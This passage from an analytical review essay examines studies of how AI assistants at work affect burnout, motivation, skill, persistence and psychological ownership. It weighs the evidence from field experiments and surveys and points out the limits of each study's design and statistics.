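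One of the larger studies, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe, and that clinicians paid more attention to patients. The study had no control group, but randomised trials have since found similar results. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes a trial in which scribes cut the time spent on notes by about 9.5% and somewhat reduced burnout and workload, although doctors had to correct clinically significant errors. Two further trials found less exhaustion or burnout.

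Gong and colleagues found no comparable relief from AI that interprets scans or advises on clinical decisions. Its effects on workload were mixed, and it sometimes added work, though the evidence is very weak. A plausible reason is that AI scribes take over paperwork, while a radiologist who gets a second opinion from AI still has to read the scan and then check the AI's reading too.

### Help when people get stuck

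In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business-software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and some agents were already using it in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agents could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

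The assistant was most useful for unfamiliar problems. It shortened chats by 15% on the topics an agent had met least often and by 10% on those she knew best. Even a new agent can reset a password, but without the assistant, one who has never set up child support deductions from an employee's wages would have to put the customer on hold and search for the answer.

Customers also treated the agents better. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the tone of their messages improved by 0.18 points, or half a standard deviation. They asked for a manager in about 6% of chats before the change and almost a quarter less often after it. People regularly swear at staff in this job, so kinder messages improve working conditions. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who left was about 10 percentage points lower than the usual 25%.

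Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious about the drop in turnover than about their other results. An agent leaves only once, so they could not compare the same person with and without AI, and the company may have given the assistant first to people it expected to stay. Managers also thought that agents might have earned larger bonuses with the assistant, so agents may have stayed partly for the money, and nobody asked them whether they liked the work more.

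Some evidence suggests that agents became more capable and did not merely copy the suggestions. The assistant occasionally broke down for minutes or hours. After one month of using it, agents were hardly faster during these outages than they had been before they had AI, but after three months they were faster. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats. Still, an agent who has learned to handle a problem by watching good answers succeed has gained some of the kind of competence that matters for motivation.

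### Reach into other people's work

AI may also let people attempt work they used to leave to colleagues. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day developing an idea, such as a new product or package, for a real problem in their own business unit. The company normally starts this kind of work with a very small team from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side. The researchers therefore randomly assigned people to work either alone or in a pair, with one person from R&D and one from the commercial side, and with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

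Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how. Participants rated their enthusiasm, energy, excitement, anxiety, frustration and distress immediately before and after the task. The table gives the results in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| Condition | People | Quality of proposal | Change in positive emotions | Change in negative emotions |
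|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | 230 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair, with AI | 252 | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI produced work that averaged only 0.15 SD better than that of pairs without it, a difference that could be chance. But pairs with AI had the largest share of outstanding proposals, with about 15% ranking in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% for people working alone without AI. AI improved people's emotions at least as much as it improved the quality of their work. The evidence that it reduced negative emotions is weaker than the evidence that it increased positive ones, and for pairs the reduction is not statistically significant after controlling for seniority, experience and earlier use of AI.

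AI appears to help people work outside their specialty. Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Among people who seldom worked on new products, those working alone with AI scored 0.32 SD higher than similar people without it. In Hackman and Oldham's terms, a marketer who can work out the technical side of her own idea has more skill variety and does more of the whole task herself.

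Whether AI widens a person's reach depends on how much of the thinking they do themselves. A substantial share of study participants submitted proposals in which more than 75% of the sentences came almost word for word from the AI. Some may have directed the AI through many rounds of questions and corrections, but others may have contributed little to the broader proposals they submitted.

### The novelty objection

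People often enjoy a new tool because it is new. Many people take an early experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), as a warning of this. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang gave college-educated professionals two short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let a random half use ChatGPT for the second. About two-thirds of those who got access had never used ChatGPT before.

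In the final version of their study, with 453 participants, Noy and Zhang report that ChatGPT cut the average time on a task by 40% and raised quality by 18%. People who used it also enjoyed the task more, by about half a standard deviation. The difference in enjoyment was gone in a follow-up survey two weeks later and had not returned after two months. Noy and Zhang interpret the initial boost as a reaction to using the technology for the first time.

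The follow-up is weaker evidence of fading than it appears. On the day, participants rated how much they had enjoyed one task; two weeks later, they rated their satisfaction with their whole job. Most were also not using ChatGPT at work by then. In the previous week, 34% of those who had received access had used it, against 18% of those who had not. Even if using ChatGPT raised job satisfaction by half a standard deviation, this difference in use would produce a gap of only 0.08 SD between the groups (0.16 × 0.5), which a survey of about 420 people would probably miss. The follow-up shows that half an hour with ChatGPT had no large effect on job satisfaction two weeks later, but it doesn't show whether regular users go on enjoying it.

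Besides novelty, satisfaction with the pay may explain some of the enjoyment. Noy and Zhang paid by the task, not by the hour, so most people with ChatGPT earned at least as much for about ten minutes' less work.

The objection applies more strongly to the experiment at Procter & Gamble, which measured feelings over a single day. Participants had signed up to learn about generative AI, so those in the two conditions without it may have been disappointed. Asking about emotions just before the task would account for any disappointment they already felt, but not for any that built up later. Among participants who worked with AI, those whose mood improved most were also those whose expectations of using AI in future rose most. Either excitement about a new tool or real help from it would produce that pattern.

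Some benefits have lasted longer. The support agents' customers remained more polite after the first weeks, and the agents, including those who were sceptical at first, followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time. Scribes seem to help doctors for at least about a month. But these findings concern how customers treat agents, how much agents use the assistant and how exhausted doctors are, rather than how much people enjoy their work. To answer the objection, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly, over many months, how much they enjoy the same work. Enjoyment may not last where people leave most of the work to AI, since the next section describes how it rose under passive use and later reversed.

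### Pleasure in the result and meaning in the work

None of these experiments measured how meaningful people found their work, and even lasting enjoyment would not show that it had become more meaningful. Correlational surveys, covered in a later section, also find benefits but mostly measure satisfaction.

Results on the closest measures of a sense of achievement are less encouraging than those on enjoyment. Noy and Zhang asked people how skilled and effective they had felt during the task. ChatGPT raised these ratings by 0.19 SD (95% interval −0.01 to 0.39), which is less than half the gain in enjoyment and may have been no gain at all. This is unsurprising, because most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI seem to have had a good day and wrote better proposals, but they were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their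 proposals to rank in the top tenth.

I think the best argument that AI can make work more meaningful is that meaning comes less from skill than from doing good for others. Social impact had the largest weight in De Schouwer and colleagues' estimates, and a doctor who looks at her patient instead of a keyboard may well feel more useful. But the argument holds only if the work helps people more, and work can look better on paper without doing so.

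AI can raise customer service agents' ratings without helping them solve more problems. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which randomly gave some of its support agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Chats became shorter and customers rated the service more highly, but they came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. An agent who judged her usefulness by her ratings would think she was solving more people's problems, when she was mostly handling them faster and more pleasantly.

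### Who gains and who loses

Some people's work can also get worse even when the average improves. At Alibaba, the agents with the lowest earlier ratings gained the most, while those in the top fifth received lower ratings with AI and more of their customers had to come back. Agents there handle several chats at once, and the top performers who used AI spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well, but they did not ask how the agents felt about it.

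This is the reverse of what happened at the telemarketing company, where skilled agents flourished and the less skilled struggled. The difference is probably due to which part of the job the AI did. The telemarketing bot took the easy part and left people with the hard part, which suits those who are good at it. The support assistants helped with the hard part, which matters most to people who would otherwise get stuck and adds little for experts. Whether staff will welcome an AI system therefore likely depends on how skilled they are and what work it leaves them.

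Workers may not keep these gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the software company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. Managers also told the researchers that contact centres commonly raise performance targets when too many agents meet them. With the assistant, a new agent might at first have politer customers, quicker answers and a larger bonus, but a year later need it just to reach the new target.

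## What happens to control, skill and motivation when AI does part of the task

When AI does part of a task, it makes choices and removes difficulties that the person would otherwise have faced. A new support agent who needs an AI assistant to reach her target, for example, may do better work than she could alone, but she chooses fewer of her own words and solves fewer problems unaided. Self-determination theory traces motivation to autonomy, competence and relatedness, so there is reason to expect that people will find such work less interesting for its own sake.

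### From fewer choices to less motivation

When the copywriter from the earlier sections writes an advertisement for a savings account, she makes dozens of small decisions, such as whom to address, what to promise and whether to risk a joke. A draft from the software settles all of them at once. She can reverse a decision only if she notices it, and she will hardly feel that she made the ones she overlooked.

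Competence depends more on working through difficulties. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* argues that people build self-efficacy through "mastery experiences", in which they succeed at a task, and that AI takes these away when it does the critical parts. If the copywriter comes up with a headline after struggling all afternoon, she has evidence that she can write headlines, but she doesn't get that evidence when the software writes them for her.

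Each step of this argument could fail. Some choices are a burden, and people learn nothing from some difficulties. The copywriter may also feel more in control when instructing software than when writing from scratch.

Zhang and Amos (2026) asked people to imagine creative jobs and rate how meaningful they would be. As Nikolova and colleagues describe the research, Zhang and Amos first interviewed digital artists and identified two common ways of working with AI. In "prompting", the artist writes instructions and the AI produces the picture. In "mending", the artist corrects what the AI has produced. Three studies, with 157, 166 and 379 US respondents, compared work of these kinds with work done entirely by a person. Respondents consistently rated the jobs with AI as less meaningful. Lower ratings of autonomy and of the chance to use one's skills statistically explained the difference, which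 was largest among people who value work for its own sake.

This is the mechanism that self-determination theory suggests, but these studies only show how people imagine it. Nobody in them used an AI model or did any sustained work. The explanation also relies on respondents rating autonomy, skill and meaning for the same imagined job. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI art may rate all three low, which would make autonomy and skill seem to explain meaning even if they had no effect on it.

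### Returning to work without AI

In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report four online experiments, with 3,562 participants in total, in which people used AI and were then asked how they felt. Participants brainstormed ideas or wrote short workplace texts, such as Facebook posts, emails and performance reviews of an imaginary subordinate. According to Braun's (2025) Fortune article, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, one group had ChatGPT's help with the first task but not the second, while another group worked unaided on both. Braun does not say which version of ChatGPT they used. The experiments covered two tasks in succession, not regular use.

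AI improved people's work on the first task. The researchers' own summary, the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, describes performance reviews that were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails that were warmer and more encouraging. A review with these features does not necessarily help the subordinate. The improvement did not carry over to the second task, which is hardly surprising, since seeing a well-phrased performance review is little help with brainstorming.

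People who used ChatGPT for the first task felt less in control during it, and their sense of control returned when they did the second task alone. But their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average across the studies, and their boredom rose by 20%. The feelings of people who worked alone on both tasks stayed fairly steady, so neither tiredness nor a duller second task can easily explain the change.

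The two percentages are hard to compare because they depend on where each rating started. If people rated both feelings from 1 to 7, a fall in motivation from 5.0 to 4.45 would be 11%, and a rise in boredom from 2.5 to 3.0 would be 20%, even though boredom changed by slightly fewer points. Boredom may therefore have changed no more than motivation did.

Oddly, control and motivation moved in opposite directions in these results. If people lose motivation because AI takes control away from them, they should regain some when they get control back. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI removes the most demanding and stimulating parts of a task, and that the sharp contrast then makes solo work boring. But solo work restores those parts, so on this explanation it should have been more interesting than the work with AI.

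*Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom* reports that people are more bored when they feel they have either very little control or a great deal of it, perhaps because complete mastery leaves nothing to learn. A strong sense of control might therefore explain why participants who had used ChatGPT became more bored during the second task. But those who never used it presumably had just as much control over that task, and they did not become noticeably more bored. The two groups differed in what they had done a few minutes earlier.

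### A loss or a contrast

Writing an email unaided may feel tedious after using ChatGPT because the earlier task was easier, just as ordinary walking feels slow after a moving walkway. If so, the fall in motivation comes from comparing the two tasks and does not show that using AI was demotivating.

The invented ratings below show three ways AI could affect motivation. In each case, a person who works alone both times gives a steady rating of 5.0 out of 7.

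| What AI does | First task, with AI | Second task, alone | Change between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the first task more interesting, with no after-effect | 5.6 | 5.0 | −11% |
| Leaves the first task as interesting as usual but spoils the second | 5.0 | 4.45 | −11% |
| Makes the first task less interesting, and the loss lasts | 4.45 | 4.45 | 0% |

The third row shows the simple version of the mechanism, in which AI reduces motivation by taking over choices and difficulties. Motivation doesn't fall between the tasks in this row, because it has already fallen during AI use. In the first row, it falls between the tasks only because a temporary rise during AI use ends. The fall that Wu and colleagues report is therefore poor evidence that people lose motivation while using AI.

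Researchers can separate these cases by comparing ratings on each task, as well as the change between tasks, with those of the group that worked alone both times. If people who used AI on the first task rated it lower than this group did, that would show a loss during AI use. Lower ratings on the second task, which both groups did alone, would show an after-effect. That could happen because the solo task seems dull compared with the one before it, or because using AI reduced people's interest in that kind of work altogether.

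To separate those causes, researchers need a group that uses AI for both tasks. If AI reduces interest in the work itself, this group should lose motivation too, but if the fall comes from the contrast between working with AI and working alone, its ratings should hold steady. A group that starts with a template or a colleague's draft instead of AI would also be useful. Any easy start should produce a contrast, so a similar fall in this group would suggest that AI has no special effect. The effect of a contrast should also fade after a few more solo tasks, while a real loss of interest could persist.

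Even if solo work is only disappointing by contrast with AI-assisted work, the effect could matter, because most people who use AI at work also do a lot without it. Nikolova and colleagues cite survey evidence that 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, and that it accounted for 5.2% of all US work hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they spend roughly 12% of their work time with AI (5.2 / 43) and the rest without it. They must switch back to solo work often, and a small disappointment each time could add up.

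There is some evidence that AI assistance lowers motivation even without a switch between tasks. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), 201 people rated their intrinsic motivation about half a standard deviation lower for their AI-assisted creative work than for the work they did alone. A contrast with the previous task can't easily explain that difference.

### Copying compared with collaborating

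An experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) shows that the effects of AI may depend greatly on how people use it. They recruited 269 professionals in human resources, communications and management through Prolific and registered their plans in advance. Participants did two writing tasks typical of their occupations. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, one group did the first task by hand, a second copied AI-generated text, and a third wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. Everyone did the second task by hand.

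The whole session took 20 to 30 minutes, according to *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, a summary from Yin's university, Penn State. The summary refers only to "AI tools", without naming a model. The table compares the people who copied with those who wrote by hand both times. Lee and colleagues call the second measure "work meaningfulness", but in a half-hour session it is closer to task meaning.

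| Measure | Straight after copying from AI | After returning to manual writing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Meaning | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Psychological ownership | Nearly 20% lower | No lasting fall reported |
| Enjoyment of the task | Higher | Large drop from the first task |
| Satisfaction with the result | Higher | 21% lower |

Enjoyment and satisfaction immediately rose by as much as 29%. People enjoyed copying and were pleased with what they handed in, but they found the work less meaningful and trusted their own ability less. A survey of satisfaction taken after the first task would have shown only the gains. Ownership probably recovered because the second text was entirely the writer's own.

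In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people who drafted first and then used AI gave ratings of self-efficacy, meaning and ownership similar to those of people who wrote by hand. Their satisfaction also held up better when they went back to manual writing. But with about 90 people in each group, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 SD, so it may have missed a modest negative effect of using AI this way.

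These results separate a loss from a contrast effect better than those of Wu and colleagues. Self-efficacy and meaning were already lower after the first task, before anyone had switched to working alone, so a contrast between tasks cannot have caused this. The later fall in satisfaction is harder to interpret. Satisfaction fell below the level of people who had always written without AI, so it did more than return to normal after a boost from AI. But people who have just submitted a polished AI document may be disappointed with their own prose simply because they compare the two.

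Lack of practice may also explain why the people who copied from AI felt less capable and less satisfied in the second task. They had not yet written anything, while the people who wrote by hand and those who drafted before using AI had each written one document of this kind. Adding a group that copied a colleague's text in the first half of the session would show whether the effect comes from using AI or from skipping the work by any means.

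The researchers also told people to copy the AI's text. An employee ordered to paste text she didn't write loses autonomy both to the AI and to whoever gave the order. She may feel differently when she chooses to paste it to finish a tedious memo quickly.

The immediate pleasure of copying doesn't seem to extend to all kinds of writing, either. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that a passive role in the early stages of creative work can lower satisfaction. In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025) report that AI improved performance in creative writing but made the experience worse. Many people are probably glad not to have to write a routine announcement, but someone writing a story may have been looking forward to writing the beginning.

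The most important limitation for the copywriter is the order of the work. The people who collaborated wrote first and then used AI, whereas she corrects drafts written by the software. She does more than the people who copied but contributes less to the original idea than the people who collaborated. Lee and colleagues did not test this arrangement, which Nikolova and colleagues expect to become common. It is much closer to what Zhang and Amos call mending, which their respondents expected to be less meaningful than doing the whole job. The good results for collaborative use therefore do not show that editing AI drafts keeps work meaningful.

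Lee and colleagues followed the experiment with a survey of 270 people about how they use AI in their jobs, and found similar patterns for tasks other than writing. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to the experiment, but respondents had chosen how to use AI, and those who already cared little about a task may have been the most likely to copy. A conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Performance*, reports that AI use also lowered meaning and ownership among 408 participants, though high job satisfaction weakened the effect.

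### Confidence and unedited acceptance

A much larger study found a similar connection between passive use and low confidence. Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral candidate at Middlesex University, had 1,923 North American workers use generative AI for ten simulated work tasks, such as planning with incomplete information and putting steps in order. The workers did not all use the same model; Baldeo encouraged them to use widely available commercial systems as they normally would, according to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026).

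Participants who changed, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions were more confident in their own reasoning, and felt more authorship of the work, than those who accepted them with little revision. Across the tasks, 58% agreed that "AI did most of the thinking". These findings come from a press release by ID Quotient (2026), which Baldeo runs, so the account is not disinterested. It is fairly restrained, though, and the firm says the results do not support claims that AI causes cognitive decline.

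The study cannot show that accepting AI's suggestions lowers confidence, because Baldeo did not randomly assign people to accept them. An experienced project manager will spot a flaw in the AI's schedule and rewrite it, while a beginner may see nothing wrong and keep it. The manager was probably more confident beforehand. Task difficulty could also link accepting suggestions to low confidence, since people facing a hard problem are likely both to lean on AI and to doubt their own reasoning.

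The size of the sample doesn't solve this problem. A stronger design would measure confidence before the first task, then require a random half of the participants to revise the AI's output. The experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to this design. It found lower self-efficacy after copying, which is better evidence of causation than Baldeo's correlation, even though the experiment had a seventh as many participants.

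### Giving up sooner

People may report their confidence and interest inaccurately. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether people kept trying. In their first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so these participants could get the correct answer immediately by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay. The session lasted about 13 minutes.

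People who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a participant who was bad at fractions could meet that requirement by copying from the AI. They also excluded people who failed an attention check. Together, the exclusions removed about 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so the AI group probably kept more of its weakest members.

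A second experiment, of about 15 minutes, fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. It also gave the group without AI a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and removed the sidebar before the final problems. Among the 585 people left in the sample, those who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, a gap of 6 percentage points compared with 17 in the first experiment. The skip rate was 10% for those who had used GPT-5 and 7% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues report a similar overall pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, but on fractions the evidence for a loss of skill is modest and the evidence for a loss of persistence is weak.

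The effect may depend on how people use the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of the people with GPT-5 said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they skipped 13% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations skipped only 5%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may not be causal. In their data, people who had GPT-5 but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Since an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, people who used it in different ways probably differed to begin with.

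Again, the difference may reflect practice rather than motivation. Unlike the people who copied answers, those without AI had just worked through 11 fraction problems. That is enough to explain why the people who copied solved fewer, and people also skip problems they don't know how to solve, however motivated they are. The result is still a concern, because if AI does the work that would have built someone's skill, they miss that improvement whether or not they also lose interest.

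### When more effort adds less

People may also put in less effort because further work improves the result less once AI has helped, a reason that has little to do with autonomy or confidence. In an experiment with professional illustrators, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025, *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*) found that AI makes a picture improve faster at first but sharply reduces what further work adds. Many of the illustrators gave up some final quality to save time.

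An invented example shows how a better tool can lead to a worse picture. Suppose an illustrator's work reaches these quality scores out of 100:

| | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 50 | 65 | 75 |
| With AI | 60 | 66 | 69 | 71 |

She thinks another hour is worth it only if it adds at least eight points. Without AI, her fourth hour adds ten. If a fifth would add only five, she stops after four hours, at 75. With AI, a second hour would add only six, so she stops after one, at 60. The picture is worse, but she has saved three hours and may like drawing as much as ever.

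This differs from the loss that self-determination theory describes. If the illustrator stops early because the work no longer feels like hers, a bonus for quality may not restore her interest. But a client who pays more for the last ten points could persuade her to continue if she stops because the extra hours achieve so little. A manager who sees only the finished picture could not tell why she stopped. Chen and colleagues' result is also a reason not to treat every fall in effort as a sign of unhappiness.

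### From half an hour to months of work

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, yet researchers often draw conclusions about careers from them. Wu and colleagues write that a lack of intrinsic motivation can lead over time to disengagement and even burnout. Yin says that relying passively on AI could make employees enjoy their jobs less in the long term. Both could be right, but their experiments were too short to test these claims.

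The effects must level off at some point. If each session of copying took away a further 10% of a person's self-efficacy, only 12% would remain after 20 sessions (0.9²⁰), and anyone who used AI every day would be helpless within a month. Half-hour experiments are too short to show whether the effects level off after the first session or much later, or whether people recover completely.

There are good reasons to expect some of these effects to fade. A copywriter who switches between AI and solo work ten times a day may stop noticing the contrast. She can also learn which tasks to keep for herself, a choice that participants in these experiments did not have. And she has a stake in her work, whereas someone paid a small fee to write a performance review for an imaginary subordinate has little reason to care about it, with or without AI.

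The harm from lost practice is more likely to grow with time. Skipping a dozen fraction problems matters little, but a junior copywriter who goes two years without writing a first draft will probably be bad at it. Her low self-efficacy, or lack of confidence in her ability to draft, would then be accurate, and reassurance would not improve it.

Yet the best evidence from months of real work suggests that people can gain skill by using AI. The support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied eventually got faster even during the assistant's outages, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. Although these agents may seem passive, an agent who sends a suggested answer still has to conduct the conversation, and she sees within minutes whether the answer solved the customer's problem. A participant who types "answer?" beside a fraction, by contrast, need not think about fractions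 at all. Whether people gain or lose skill may therefore depend less on how much of the text they write than on whether they still have to follow the reasoning and see how it turns out.

Longer studies that measure motivation are scarce. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), which covers thinking skills and not motivation, notes a particular lack of research that follows adults and professionals over time. In a field experiment that PsyPost describes in *AI boosts worker creativity only if they use specific thinking strategies*, researchers randomly gave ChatGPT accounts to some of 250 employees at a Chinese technology consultancy. The experiment lasted about a week, but it measured the employees' creativity and not how interested they felt.

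A useful experiment would randomly assign people in real jobs to copy from AI, edit its drafts, write their own draft before using it, or work without it. It would run for several months and include regular days when everyone worked alone. Researchers could then compare how people rate their first solo task after using AI with how they rate their work at the end of a solo day. If a copywriter is bored in the morning but absorbed in her work by the afternoon, her boredom came from the contrast with using AI. If she is still struggling at the end of the day, she may have lost skill, interest or both, and a test of her unaided writing would help to show which.

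## Whether people feel AI-assisted work is their own

A copywriter may keep both her skill and her interest in advertising, yet feel that a finished campaign has little to do with her. She has then lost psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. This feeling often differs from legal ownership. For example, she has always thought of her good advertisements as hers, even though her clients owned the rights.

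### Where the feeling comes from

*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) applies a theory of psychological ownership by Pierce and colleagues to writing with AI. The theory traces ownership to three sources: control over a thing, close knowledge of it, and labour invested in it. When the copywriter wrote an advertisement from scratch, she had all three. She decided what it said, knew which jokes she had cut and why, and had spent a day on it.

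AI drafting can weaken people's sense of ownership by reducing their control over the work, their knowledge of it, and the effort they put into it. A writer choosing from thirty AI drafts can reject any of them, but she made few of the decisions in the one she keeps. She can't explain why it promises "peace of mind" instead of a better interest rate, because she never weighed the two. She has also spent only ten minutes on it. Control, knowledge, and effort don't have to decline together, though. If she spends an afternoon using the software to rework one line, she may know the text intimately and have worked hard on it, although few of the words are hers.

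In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People tended to feel the work was not their own when they had only approved what the AI produced. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. Another felt no responsibility for AI-generated code because they did not understand much of it.

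Being able to do the work unaided seemed to matter less. Only 42% were sure they could have done the task that felt like their own without AI, compared with 63% for the task that did not. Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but could not draw, and AI let them make the pictures they had imagined. *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership* (Polimetla and Gero, 2025) uses a definition that allows for this, because a person can feel that part of a work is theirs, such as the vision but not the drawing.

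The survey can only suggest such patterns. Only 52 people completed it, and the researchers recruited them largely through their own networks, which included many heavy AI users. The work that people didn't feel was their own was also often routine emails or formatting, which they might not have been proud of anyway.

### Feeling like the owner and signing as the author

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, varied how much control people had over a text. In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, 30 participants each produced four postcards to a friend, as if from New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of one written by OpenAI's model GPT-3, chose one from three GPT-3 versions, and were simply given one. They then rated who each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI".

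People felt much less ownership of AI-written postcards than of the one they had written themselves, whether they edited, chose or simply received the AI's text. Editing made them feel more in control than choosing or receiving did, but it did not reliably make the text feel more like theirs. Still, people who felt more in control of a given kind of postcard also tended to feel more ownership of it. With only 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of editing. Also, the question about who *should* own the text measures judgements of entitlement, which may differ from feelings of ownership.

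For half of the participants, Draxler and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each person's own writing. The resulting postcards matched that person's style more closely, but people felt no more ownership of them. Matching a person's style may not be enough to make the text feel like theirs if they didn't choose the words. With groups of 15, though, the study could have detected only a large effect.

Participants also posted the postcards on a website and filled in the author's name. For each kind of AI-written postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI, and most signed with their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar finding by Wasi and colleagues, whose participants would claim authorship of AI content they did not feel they owned. Those participants felt less ownership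 of creative texts such as poems than of emails, perhaps because people expect a poem to express its author.

How often people credit AI seems to depend heavily on how they are asked. In a second study by Draxler and colleagues, 96 people received a finished postcard and picked its authors from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3". This time, 71 credited the AI. Many people in the first study may have left AI out because they did not think to list a tool as an author, rather than because they wanted to deceive anyone.

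The second study also compared AI with a human ghostwriter. Each participant received two postcards written by GPT-3, but was told that one was by an AI and the other by a person called Sasha. People felt slightly more ownership (0.21 SD) of the postcard they believed an AI had written. The loss of ownership in this study therefore seems to have come from letting someone else write the text rather than from anything specific to AI.

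Draxler and colleagues also conclude that people credit an AI less readily than a person, since 79 of the 96 participants credited the human ghostwriter. This conclusion is less secure, because only eight fewer credited the AI, and the published counts could give a test statistic of at most 8, not the 31.9 reported.

### Larger losses for experts?

*Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026) gave 162 Chinese university students 20 minutes to make 30 seconds of music on a cyberpunk theme, and varied how much of the work the AI did. With low automation, the AI suggested chords or short continuations, and the students developed the melody and structure. With medium automation, it generated phrases and rhythms for them to rework and combine. With high automation, it produced the whole piece, and they could make one small edit. Students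 with at least six years of formal training counted as experts, and those with at most two counted as novices. All the students rated their ownership of the music from 1 to 7.

| | Low automation | Medium automation | High automation | Fall from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4.92 | 4.57 | 4.03 | 0.89 |
| Experts | 5.23 | 4.71 | 3.82 | 1.41 |

Both experts and novices felt less ownership as the AI did more. One argument is that experts lose more because high automation takes over the judgements they have trained for years to make. This is plausible, since a novice who receives a finished piece gives up fewer decisions she could have made well.

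But more than half of the experts' extra loss arises because they felt more ownership to begin with, and they ended up only 0.21 points below the novices. The difference between the two declines could also easily be due to chance, judging by the published averages and spreads. The F-value, which compares differences between groups with the variation within them, is about 1.4 when calculated from those figures, but He reports 4.08. The same calculation reproduces He's figure for mental effort, which did fall more steeply among experts. The evidence that automation lowers ownership is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does so more for experts. Everyone in the study worked with AI, so the study didn't measure how much ownership people lose when AI only suggests the chords.

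*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of personal goals that an AI had written for them, and that this loss was about 55% larger for those with low general self-efficacy, or confidence in their own abilities. However, self-efficacy explained only an extra 1.5% of the variation in ownership. This finding is compatible with larger losses among experts, because a trained musician may doubt herself in the rest of her life. An expert might lose ownership because she would otherwise have made more of the decisions, and an unconfident person because she defers to the AI's version of what she wants.

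### Work that people remember making

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg asked people about creative work from their own lives, which they probably cared about more than a postcard from an imaginary trip. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* reports three studies with 651 people in total, all of whom used AI at least twice a week. Each person recalled one work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, in random order, and rated both on seven-point scales. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the work made alone and the second is for the work made with AI.

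| Rating | Study 1 (201 people, US) | Study 2 (250 people, UK) | Study 3 (200 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.14 → 4.95 | 6.21 → 4.97 | 6.15 → 5.30 |
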